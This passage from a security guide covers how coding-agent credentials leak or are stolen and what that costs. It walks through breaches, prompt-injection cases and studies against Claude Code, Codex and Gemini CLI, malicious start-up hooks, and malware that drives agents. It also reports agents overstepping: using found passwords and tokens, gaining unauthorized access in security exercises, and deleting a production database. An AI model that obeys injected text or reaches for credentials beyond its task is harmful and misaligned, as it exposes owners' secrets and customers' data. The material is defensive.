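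On most machines the plan failed because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which Cursor normally lacks. Where it worked, the attacker could have read whatever the user account could read, including an agent's login file. Cursor told users with affected machines to replace all the credentials those machines could reach. It also warned that uninstalling the extension might leave other parts of the malware running.

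Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained how the attacker had reached the marketplace:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks.
2. The storage held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed.
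3. Those credentials opened some of the outside services that Cursor used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. A credential from Cursor's internal data then let the attacker place the altered extension on the cache, the temporary store from which the marketplace delivers its files.

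Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed in those records, but the exposure started a chain of events that ended with malware in a marketplace. The marketplace gets its extensions from the Open VSX registry, which never contained the altered copy. Checking the registry would therefore not have revealed the problem, just as reading codexui-android's code on GitHub did not. In both cases, finding the problem required examining the files that reached the user's own machine.

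### Companies that store other people's keys

Attackers can also steal keys from third-party services. Many services ask customers for a provider key so that the service can call the model for them, and a break-in at one service exposes many customers' keys at once.

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from several providers. Its makers also run OpenCode Console, which lets a team share access to those models. Poireault (2026) explains in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that Console stores the team's keys and uses them to send requests, so members never see them. This keeps the keys off members' laptops but puts the keys of many teams in one place.

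On October 17, 2026, OpenCode announced that attackers had broken in the night before and reached an old system it was retiring. The company said that keys customers had saved for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic "may have been exposed", and that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. Poireault also reports the chief executive's claim that OpenCode as a whole has 13 million monthly users, but the percentage refers only to Console users, so the two figures can't be combined to estimate how many keys may have been exposed.

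OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said that people who used only the OpenCode program on their own machines were not affected, because their keys never reach the company. Some users who had stored keys in Console reported unauthorized charges. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the attackers had obtained.

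OpenCode said the incident was related to a "distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which requires a great many requests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) notes that some sceptics saw an ordinary break-in and no proof that anyone had used the keys for distillation. OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in or how it had stored the keys. Those details matter more to customers than the thieves' purpose, because they would show whether the same weakness could remain elsewhere.

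Three days after OpenCode's announcement, attackers broke into Railway, which hosts customers' software. Customers give Railway the environment variables their programs need, and Railway keeps them encrypted until a program starts. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) say in *Incident Report* that the attackers obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed the intrusion about six and a half hours after the first exploit. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attackers used a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' software, and stole data that included AI keys and cloud credentials.

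Encrypting the variables did not prevent this, because a host must be able to decrypt them to run the customer's program. A customer whose own code and settings were faultless would still have lost the key.

Companies that help others test AI products hold similar collections of credentials. SecurityWeek reports that one such company, Braintrust, had a security incident and then warned every customer organization that had stored AI provider keys with it. Braintrust had not found broad exposure at that point and described the warning as a precaution.

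### Keys that people publish by accident

Sometimes the owner publishes the key and a thief only has to find it. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 Google Cloud keys in the public code of websites, according to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026). OECD's *Exposed Google API Keys Enable Unauthorized Access to Gemini AI and Data* (2026) notes that developers had previously considered it safe to put these keys in public code.

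The keys originally identified a project for billing. When someone switched on the Gemini interface for a project, its existing keys could also call Gemini, and Google gave no explicit warning. Suppose Ana put a Google key in her website's code in 2022 to display a map, and in 2026 she enables Gemini on the same project for a nightly job. Anyone who copies the old key from the page might now be able to run Gemini at her expense, even if she stored the server's own key carefully. Truffle's count of exposed keys shows that thousands of people were in a similar position, but it doesn't measure what share of all keys leak.

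Coding agents' records of their own work are a new place where secrets can leak. In a note on a personal blog, Foma (2026) describes an October 2026 warning about an agent called Hermes. When a request to a model failed, Hermes saved the full request, including the bearer token, for later diagnosis. Its export function left out the obvious files, such as `.env`, the stored login and the session transcripts, but included these error records. A user who shared an exported profile could therefore have shared a working credential.

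Foma found seven such records on one machine, each with a live token. In a separate test, Foma put a fake token in an error record and ran a program that collects evidence after a security incident. The evidence file contained the full token. Hermes now masks the token before saving a record, but this change does not clean existing records.

This is one user's experience with one agent, but the records that Cursor shared with Fireworks leaked credentials in much the same way. According to Foma, an agent must see credentials to do its work, so any record of what it saw may contain them. Owners have reason to search an agent's log for secrets before posting it in a public bug report.

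### Approving someone else's login

The device-code login is open to phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into granting access. A thief can start a login on their own machine and send the resulting code to the owner with a plausible request to enter it on the provider's sign-in page. The page is genuine, so checking its address does not help. If the owner approves, the thief's machine gets the login without any malware. The login's design makes this possible, but none of the 2026 incidents above is known to have started this way. Ana can avoid it by entering a code only when she has just started the login herself.

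### Which thefts reach the server?

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from personal computers. Okta's figures for Anthropic come from browser cookies, and a typical rented server has no browser. Infostealers usually depend on a person opening a malicious download, which seldom happens on a machine that only runs scheduled jobs. The altered Claude Code extension also seems not to have affected ordinary Linux servers, since Cursor's notice lists only macOS and Windows builds.

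Malicious packages can reach a server directly, because people install npm packages there just as they do on laptops. If an agent runs on the server, its error records are there too. A break-in at a hosting company exposes the secrets it holds for its customers' programs, while a break-in at a service such as OpenCode Console exposes a key no matter where its owner uses it. Attackers also look for weak points in servers that face the internet. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw attackers systematically probing its public systems in May. METR had received a tip that they might want access to advanced models. An attempt to get internal data through an exposed address failed.

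Thefts of a coding agent's login file from a small rented server are harder to confirm. Cyborghound suspected that someone had copied Claude Code's credentials from such a server before the server was deleted, but also considered a browser extension and a stolen browser session as possible causes. Cyborghound's report does not establish which it was.

Outsiders can also steal the server's credentials from the owner's laptop, because the owner usually sets up the server's access there. If Ana logs in to Codex on her laptop and copies `auth.json` to the server, the original stays on the laptop, where malware can find it. If she creates a one-year Claude Code token on the laptop, the token appears in her terminal and may also remain in a note or a settings file. The laptop often holds the SSH key to the server too. Unless a passphrase or another check protects that key, a thief who copies it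 can log in and read the server's files.

A stolen browser session may even be enough to create a new credential. Claude Code's one-year token requires approval from someone signed in to the owner's account, and a thief with a working claude.ai session might be able to give that approval. The thief would then have their own token, which would not be on Ana's server or in any of her files. Okta's counts of browser sessions are therefore relevant to an unattended server too. They don't measure how many servers thieves reached this way, but they give Ana a reason to check the laptop for malware before she uses it to create a one-year token.

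## How can the agent itself leak or misuse credentials?

A coding agent reads text from many sources and chooses its next action based on that text. It runs commands as the user who owns the credential files, and it can usually reach the internet. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent may therefore obtain a secret without breaking into the server. Most programs that hold a secret, by contrast, do one narrow job with it. A backup program, for example, reads a key and copies files to a fixed address without acting on anything written in those files.

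### What a theft through the agent requires

Suppose Ana's nightly job collects new bug reports from her public GitHub repository and asks Claude Code to fix them. A stranger files an ordinary-looking report that also asks the agent to publish the contents of a credential file. The theft works only if the agent reads the stranger's text, can open the file, and can send its contents out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

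Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft. If the job collects only reports that Ana wrote, the stranger cannot get instructions to the agent. If the agent runs under an account that cannot open the file, it cannot publish the secret. If the agent can read the file but cannot send data anywhere the stranger can see, the stranger never receives the secret. Ana could still suffer other harm, since an agent with no internet access can delete files.

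Untrusted text is dangerous because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in one stream. Nakibly and Babo (2026) note in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that models have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a bug report, but the report still enters the same stream as the model's own instructions.

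Owners can easily overlook a way for secrets to leave the server. An agent allowed to comment on a public issue can publish a secret there, even if a firewall blocks every unfamiliar address. An attacker could use a pull request or a public build log just as well.

### Prompt injection on CI runners

Many CI runners give an attacker all of this at once. GitHub Actions can start a job when somebody opens an issue, and the job often holds a token for the repository and other secrets. In December 2025, *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of the security company Aikido, described workflows that pasted text from issues, pull requests or commit messages into an agent's prompt while the agent had powerful tokens and tools. Aikido, which later exposed codexui-android, found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, though it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows.

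One detailed example comes from Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Google had allowed it only four commands, but one of them could edit issues. The security company Aikido filed an issue containing extra instructions, and the agent wrote the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue's text. Aikido did this in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real token leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

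By default, the official GitHub Actions for Claude Code and Codex block the simplest version of this attack by not running if the person who triggered the job lacks write permission to the repository. An owner can switch this check off by opening `allowed_non_write_users` (Claude Code) or `allow-users` (Codex) to everyone. Daelman found that with Claude Code's check off, an attacker who could start the job could almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token. The attack worked even when the workflow did not paste the issue into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. Codex also removes the agent's administrator rights by default, so an owner would have to weaken two settings to be vulnerable.

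The permission check applies to the person who started the job, not to whoever wrote the text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue, the job passes the check and the agent reads whatever the stranger wrote. Ana's home-made script on a rented server has no such check unless she writes one.

Daelman recommends giving the agent fewer tools, keeping untrusted text out of prompts, treating the agent's output as untrusted code, and restricting the network addresses where a leaked GitHub token works. According to CyberScoop, Daelman also stressed that the flaw lies in the basic design of most AI models. Google's patch therefore fixed only one workflow, and other projects still have to find and fix their own vulnerable workflows.

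In 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that the problem extended to Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan's "Comment and Control" attack used pull request titles, issue texts and comments against them. VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that all three companies paid Guan a reward but published no advisories and assigned no CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws that security scanners use to recognise outdated software. If this secondary source is right, a scanner would not warn an owner who still runs a vulnerable version.

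### Attacks in real repositories

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not whether anyone attempts it. Two researchers at the security company Radware, Nakibly (also of the Technion in Israel) and Babo, looked for attempts. They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent. Automatic screening narrowed these to 5,251 items, which they reviewed by hand.

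They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 tried to steal secrets. Another 16 tried to get the agent to do unrelated work, such as promoting the attacker's repositories. The other eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that an issue had already passed review.

The attackers had often prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which an outsider would learn by reading the project's workflow files. In July 2026 someone filed what looked like a routine bug report in the repository of Gemini CLI, which Aikido had tested. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy the job's GitHub token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might print it. Nakibly and Babo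 do not report whether this or any other attack succeeded on the live system.

The count is low partly because it includes only hidden text, not instructions written openly in an issue's title or body, and because the search had limited coverage of comments. Some of the 43 may also have come from security researchers, since six of them sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that a payload ran. Those services can receive real secrets, so even a researcher's test could expose the project's secrets.

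On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 hidden attacks still had their text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for similar bugs could still read these attacks, because closing an issue does not delete its text. Only one of the targeted projects, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed the item containing the attack.

Filtering out such text by its wording is difficult. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left for review were false alarms, including vulnerability reports that quoted real payloads. Language models did little better. The second screening model labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed on 32.

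### How often injection succeeds

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the 43 attacks could work by replaying them against five models. Each model received the issue or pull request as an agent would, with a short description of its job and imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed any injected instructions. It did so in eight attacks, four of which sought secrets.

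Other researchers in 2026 wrote their own attacks and tried them on complete coding agents:

- *AutoRedClaw* (2026) ran standard indirect injections, in which the instruction arrives in material the agent reads during its work, against Codex and Claude Code.
- *CARI* (2026) introduced text into what the agent encountered at runtime, and measured whether it carried out actions such as installing an untrusted package.
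- *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in a repository's configuration and test files, then gave the agent ordinary requests such as running the tests.
- *IterInject* (2026) revised each attack repeatedly in response to how the agent had reacted to the previous attempt.

| Study | Agent or model | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo, November | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43 attacks found on GitHub | 19% |
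| Nakibly and Babo, November | GPT-5.6 Terra; Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Same 43 attacks | 0% |
| *AutoRedClaw*, October | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Standard indirect injection | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw*, October | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Standard indirect injection | 16.7% |
| *CARI*, October | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | Text introduced at runtime | 61.3% |
| *CARI*, October | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Text introduced at runtime | 58.7% |
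| *Beyond the Payload*, August | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Poisoned test file | 45.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, August | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Poisoned test file | 12.5% |
| *IterInject*, May | Claude Code | Repeatedly revised injection | 5 of 9 targets |

The rates are not comparable across studies because each used its own attacks and its own definition of success. Most of the product tests also used models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. The newer models in the replay did much better, but they faced attacks that strangers had left on GitHub, most of them probably written without much testing. In *IterInject*, an undisguised instruction succeeded on one of nine Claude Code targets, and revised attacks succeeded on five. Those five included all three targets that involved leaking information, among them a sensitive file and the environment variables. None of the three attempts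 to make lasting changes to files fully succeeded. A job that reads public issues every night gives an attacker a new attempt with each run.

An owner cannot judge a server's risk from the model alone, because the program around the model and the task also matter. With GPT-5.4, the poisoned test file succeeded in 51.3% of runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode. Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the planted instructions less often, in 31.0% of runs, when the request was to prepare the software environment and the instructions were in a configuration file.

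In the test-file runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 raised an alert only 2.5% of the time, and Claude Code 7.5%. On an unattended server, these alerts would go to a log, and someone would have to read it to notice them.

In *CARI*, both products always carried out the attacker's instructions to collect the machine's IP address and clear the agent's history, but never those to add a fake SSH key or change file permissions. The attacks that failed most used openly security-related commands or file paths, so the products may have reacted to suspicious wording more than to the harm itself. Clearing the history is a problem for owners, who might need it to work out what happened.

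Resistance to injection can also stop legitimate work. In the replay, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer to 16 of the 43 items and Opus 5.5 to 22, so an outsider might be able to use injected text to stall Ana's job without stealing anything. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code resisted more attacks than Codex but scored 36.7% for useful work during the tests, against 70% for Codex. Small, fast models are a natural choice for jobs that run on every new issue because they cost less, but one such model failed the replay.

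Removing hidden comments before the model saw them reduced successful attacks to zero. That was almost guaranteed, since all 43 were in hidden comments. This defense would not stop an instruction in a visible title, as in Guan's attack. Removing all hidden text would also break projects that use it to coordinate their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo advise removing only hidden text written by outsiders.

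The providers have mostly responded with fixes to particular workflows, limits on who may start a job, and models that are better at refusing. Anthropic also offers the auto mode described earlier. These measures lower the attacks' success rate, but it did not fall to zero across all attacks in any of the product tests above. Nakibly and Babo mainly advise that an agent that reads strangers' issues should have no secrets and no write access beyond what its task needs, a safeguard that does not depend on the model.

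### Project files that run code or redirect traffic

An attacker can sometimes exploit a coding agent through its settings, without persuading the model of anything. Claude Code reads settings from a file inside the project, `.claude/settings.json`, so that everyone on a team shares the same configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can change that file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled these settings. Check Point, the security company where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, reported the flaws between July and October 2025 and published them in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three.

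1. **Hooks.** A project could define a hook to run as soon as a session started. Claude Code displayed a general question about trusting the folder, and the wording suggested that it would ask again before running anything. When the researchers accepted, the hook ran at once. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025. Check Point's timeline gives this flaw a GitHub advisory number, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, and no CVE number.
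2. **Tool servers.** A project could list programs for Claude Code to start through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It could also approve those programs in its own settings, in which case they started before the user had answered the trust question. This is CVE-2025-59536. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.
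3. **Redirected requests.** A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, using the setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust question, and every request contained the user's API key. This is CVE-2026-21852, and NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable.

Claude Code itself sent the key, in the same form it would normally have sent to Anthropic, so the redirect needed no malicious program on the victim's machine. A firewall that allowed only approved addresses could have blocked the request, but training the model to resist prompt injection would have made no difference.

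MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes an earlier, similar flaw. A project could use plugins for Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, to run code before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project. The flaw affected Claude Code versions before 1.0.39 on machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. The recurrence suggests that developers have trouble anticipating every file that a program will treat as instructions when the agent starts.

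Anthropic's fixes make Claude Code wait for the user to trust the folder, which protects Ana at her laptop if she reads the warning. But even in the latest version, non-interactive runs skip the trust question and still run the project's hooks unless the owner chooses bare mode. If Ana's nightly job downloads a stranger's pull request and starts Claude Code inside it, a hook in that pull request can run with her account's access.

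Old versions add a further risk. Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix for CVE-2025-59536, but users who update manually had to install it themselves. A server that no one has updated since setup could still have all of these flaws.

Criminals have used start-up hooks too. OSV's *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026), entry MAL-2026-3648 in a public database of harmful packages, covers three npm packages published by one account. One of them, auth-javascript, posed as a real login library and included a working copy of it. It also contained a Linux program and a `.claude/settings.json` file that registered the program as a start-up hook. The program ran when a developer installed the package, and again whenever Claude Code opened the affected project directory.

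The hook gave the malware a second way to start, so a developer who blocked programs from running during installation, as some security guides advise, could still launch it later by opening the project with Claude Code. Deleting the running program would not be enough, because the next session would start it again.

The program collected environment variables, the contents of the home directory and information about running processes. On a typical agent server, that would include the login files for Claude Code and Codex and any token in a startup file. OSV links the packages to a campaign called IronWorm, whose malware searches for credentials to cloud services, databases, code hosting and AI developer tools. It uses stolen GitHub and npm credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, and it can hide its activity on Linux. A single infected server could spread the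 malware to anyone who installs its owner's packages. OSV does not estimate how many machines the malware reached.

### Malware that gives the agent a task

Nx is a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. On August 26, 2025, attackers published altered versions of it on npm, and these stayed available for several hours. The attackers had first stolen the Nx developers' publishing token by exploiting a faulty GitHub Actions workflow, a step that involved no AI agent.

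When a developer installed an altered version, its script collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and other secrets. If the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q command-line agent, the script started the agent with approval prompts switched off and instructed it to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it had gathered to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, where other attackers could also find it.

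The attackers' script already ran as the user and could have searched the same files without the agent. Using the agent saved them from writing a detailed search program, and a virus scanner is less likely to flag a plain-language request than code that goes through a list of wallet folders. The method requires only an agent that is logged in and can run without a person, as agents on unattended servers usually are. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not have helped, because the malware gave the agent its task through the same command that a nightly script uses.

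In the days after npm removed the altered versions, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Nx's developers stopped publishing with stored tokens and moved to a system in which the build job proves its identity to npm each time. Later attackers also obtained credentials through automated systems. Daelman writes that the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm, which spread through npm in November 2025, began with credentials that its makers had stolen through a GitHub Actions flaw. Six months later, IronWorm searched for credentials itself and used Claude Code's start-up hook to keep running.

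### Using a credential that nobody offered

An agent can also misuse credentials without any attacker. Suppose Ana asks her nightly job to repair a failing test against a practice database. The password for that database has expired. The agent searches the project for the cause, finds the live database's password in an old script, and tries it. The test passes and the job reports success, but Ana's customers may now have test data in their accounts.

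The live database accepts any valid login, including one Ana did not intend. The agent's task also gives it a reason to continue after an authentication error, because the error keeps the test from passing. In an incident that the next section covers, an agent deleted a production database at the software company PocketOS with a token it had found while working on something else.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category of cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases in the report involved real websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

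How often this happens is unclear. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic responded to the incidents by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions. An owner whose agent must download packages or deploy code cannot easily do the same.

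SecurityWeek describes a more serious case, in which a Claude model in a cybersecurity exercise reached an outside company's system that it mistook for part of the exercise. The model found a stored password, used it to obtain administrator access, and collected further credentials. It also changed account settings and read one person's private information. It had earlier tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test kept the session running until the computing budget ran out.

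Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems without authorization. In each one, Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

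That conclusion is reasonable for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about an agent that tries whatever credentials it can reach, which it may do without being told to attack anything. In the earlier example from Anthropic's engineers, the agent hit an authentication error during an ordinary task and began searching for other tokens.

Even if Ana kept all strangers' text away from her agent and blocked every unknown address, her job could still use the live database's password. She could tell the agent to use only the credentials she names, and it would probably comply most of the time, but the password would still work whenever it didn't. Taking the password off the server, or replacing it with one that allows only reading, would protect the customers' records even on a night when the agent ignored her instruction.

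## How far can the damage reach?

How far the damage reaches depends partly on how the thief got the first credential. A thief who copies only Ana's one-year Claude Code token can only send model requests, while one who gets onto her server under her user account can read that token and everything else the account can read. Ana can estimate the damage in both cases in advance.

### Estimating the blast radius

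The estimate takes three steps:

1. List what the first credential permits. The service's actual limits count here, not the purpose Ana had in mind when she created it.
2. Add every other secret that the same operating-system user can read, including login files, environment variables, SSH keys, old scripts and the agent's own records. This step does not apply if the thief has only a copied string and never reached the machine.
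3. Add what those secrets open, look for further secrets there, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

Suppose Ana's server holds the Claude Code token, a GitHub token, and an old script with the password to her customer database. It also holds an SSH key for a second server, where she keeps her backups and a key for her payment company. Someone who breaks into the first server can reach her customers' records, her backups and her payment account, although she set the machine up only to fix failing tests. The attack on Cursor followed a similar chain, from one exposed storage key to an extension marketplace.

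The same list applies when the agent makes a mistake, because the agent normally runs as the same user. Ana can also note how she would undo each kind of harm, such as by replacing a token, which takes minutes. Some harm can't be undone, such as someone copying a customer list.

### How much can a thief spend?

A stolen model credential costs money for as long as the thief can use it:

loss = spending rate × (time to notice + time to revoke)

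A quota or spending cap limits how much a thief can use or spend in total. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a spend limit, which caps what an organization can spend on the API in a month, and a rate limit, which slows a thief down by restricting how many requests the organization can make. The time to revoke a stolen credential includes working out which one the thief has, cancelling it, and waiting for the provider to stop accepting it.

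The numbers in this example are invented. A thief copies the model credential from Ana's server at 10 p.m. on Friday and uses the model at $100 an hour. Ana notices 46 hours later, on Sunday evening, and takes two hours to find and cancel the right credential, so the thief has access for 48 hours.

| Model credential on Ana's server | What limits the loss | Extra cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| API key without a cap | Only the 48 hours | $4,800 |
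| API key with a $200 monthly cap, $80 already used | The remaining $120 | $120 |
| Subscription token, paid extra usage off | The plan's allowance | $0 |
| Subscription token, extra usage on, $50 prepaid, no automatic top-up | The $50 balance | $50 |
| Subscription token, extra usage on, no monthly limit, automatic top-up | Only the time left after the allowance runs out | $4,000 |

The last row assumes that the thief uses up the plan's allowance in eight hours and that the allowance does not reset before Sunday evening. The other 40 hours then cost $100 each.

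With the capped key, the thief reaches the limit after 72 minutes. From then on, Ana's own jobs fail too, and Anthropic sends an error message with the reason and the time access resumes. If she assumes her jobs were unusually expensive and raises the cap, she gives the thief more to spend. A monthly cap also resets, so a theft she never investigates could cost another $200 the next month.

The possible charges on a Claude subscription depend on whether the owner has turned on extra usage. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* (as of November 2026), work stops at the plan's limits with extra usage off. With it on, requests continue at API prices until they reach the owner's monthly limit or use up the prepaid balance. The owner can set the monthly limit to "unlimited" and have Anthropic charge the card automatically whenever the balance runs low.

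Anthropic says these credits also cover Claude Code in the terminal. A thief with only the one-year token cannot open Ana's billing page, but heavy use of the token could still trigger automatic charges to her card. A subscription no longer has a fixed price once its owner switches on both extra usage and automatic top-up.

### Adding a key that can change code

Suppose that Ana's server also holds a GitHub token with write access. She maintains a small booking component that 200 businesses use, and GitHub automatically publishes a new version whenever the main branch changes. A thief uses the token to add malicious code to that branch. By the time Ana withdraws the new version, 20 businesses have installed it. Each spends $1,500 on checking its systems and replacing its credentials, for a total of $30,000, which is more than six times the largest loss in the table. These numbers are also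 invented.

None of the model-credential arrangements changes this result. With extra usage off, the stolen subscription token adds nothing to Ana's bill, but the thief can do just as much with the GitHub token. Revoking the GitHub token stops further changes but doesn't remove the malicious version from the 20 businesses' computers. Most of the harm falls on people who never chose to run an agent.

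The damage depends heavily on the release process. If a second person must approve changes to the main branch, a thief with Ana's token can propose malicious code but cannot publish it alone. A token that can only read a public repository would add almost nothing to the damage. Ana therefore needs to know what each token can change and what happens automatically after a change.

IronWorm, the malware that used Claude Code's start-up hook, spreads this way. The damage can then continue on machines Ana has never seen, long after she has cleaned her own server.

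### What documented thefts cost

Okta's research on stolen sessions mentions losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000 from AI theft. The original reports show that the $600,000 was never a bill, and the $25,000 was probably in Australian dollars.

The $600,000 loss at the AI evaluation group METR began on a personal cloud server, where one of its researchers was running agents in March 2026 (METR, 2026). The researcher had built a web dashboard for them, largely with AI, and put it behind a Google login. A fault silently disabled the login, which left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, got it, and used it for three weeks. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server, which would have let them keep accessing it even after METR replaced the API key.

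The model's developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is their commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The free credits also helped to hide the theft, because METR received no bill that could have alerted it. METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and spurious error messages, and its internal dashboard did not show all users which requests the provider had refused for exceeding the rate limit.

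The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data or credentials, which limited the damage. After investigating, METR concluded that the attacker had compromised nothing beyond the one key. It still replaced every credential on the server, revoked all the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop.

The figure of nearly $1 million probably comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 reports that charges reached that amount before the victim discovered and contained the theft. It names no victim, so outsiders can't check the amount. It also refers to "cases" in the plural, while Okta attributes the sum to one organization. Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect against this kind of theft, which gives it a reason to choose striking examples.

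The owner's normal usage is a poor guide to what a thief might spend, because stolen credentials can serve many customers at once. Unit 42 describes resellers known as "transfer stations" that pool stolen credentials and sell cheap access to AI models. Many of their advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces. In the cases Unit 42 handled, attackers had connected stolen credentials to such a service within minutes.

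A spending cap also fails if the stolen credential can change it. Unit 42 describes attackers using developers' accounts to create new API keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts. In her estimate, Ana should therefore assume no cap on spending after someone steals a login to the provider's billing site, even if every key on her server has a limit.

The $25,000 bill is harder to trace. Kirk (2026) says in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for Okta, that a software architect received it in April. The closest match is Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant whose case appears in Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. His bill came to A$25,672.86, or about US$18,392. Kirk does not name the architect, so the match is an inference from the date and the amount.

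Davies says the attacker used his Gemini key without stealing it. Months earlier, Davies had published a small web service that held the key. The attacker found the service's address and sent it more than 60,000 requests, and Google's software added the key to each one. Davies had a budget of A$10, but it only sent him a warning. By the time he saw it the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card, and another A$15,000 followed while he was talking to its support staff.

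The account had a spending ceiling of $2,000. According to Tom's Hardware, Google moved it to a higher tier during the attack, when spending passed $1,000, raising the ceiling to at least $20,000. A limit caps the possible loss only if the provider will not raise it automatically. The charge was eventually waived, and Davies's bank returned the payments that had gone through.

Other victims' reports give a better idea of how fast thieves can spend:

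| Victim | Amount | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | About $1,200 |
| Small software business | $82,314 | 48 hours | About $1,700 |
| Owner of an idle prototype | About $6,000 | About 40 minutes | About $9,000 |

The software business normally spent $180 a month, and its owner feared bankruptcy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The prototype's owner described the third theft on Google's developer forum, in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. The project had been idle for five months, and Google's automatic systems suspended it shortly after the spike. In another post on that forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a tire shop's website reported $7,500 in card charges within an hour, compared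 with a usual bill of about $44 a month.

At $9,000 an hour, Ana's 48 hours would cost $432,000 if no limit applied. Even if she noticed within an hour, she would lose more than in the original example. At that rate, a firm cap protects her much better than an alert she has to read.

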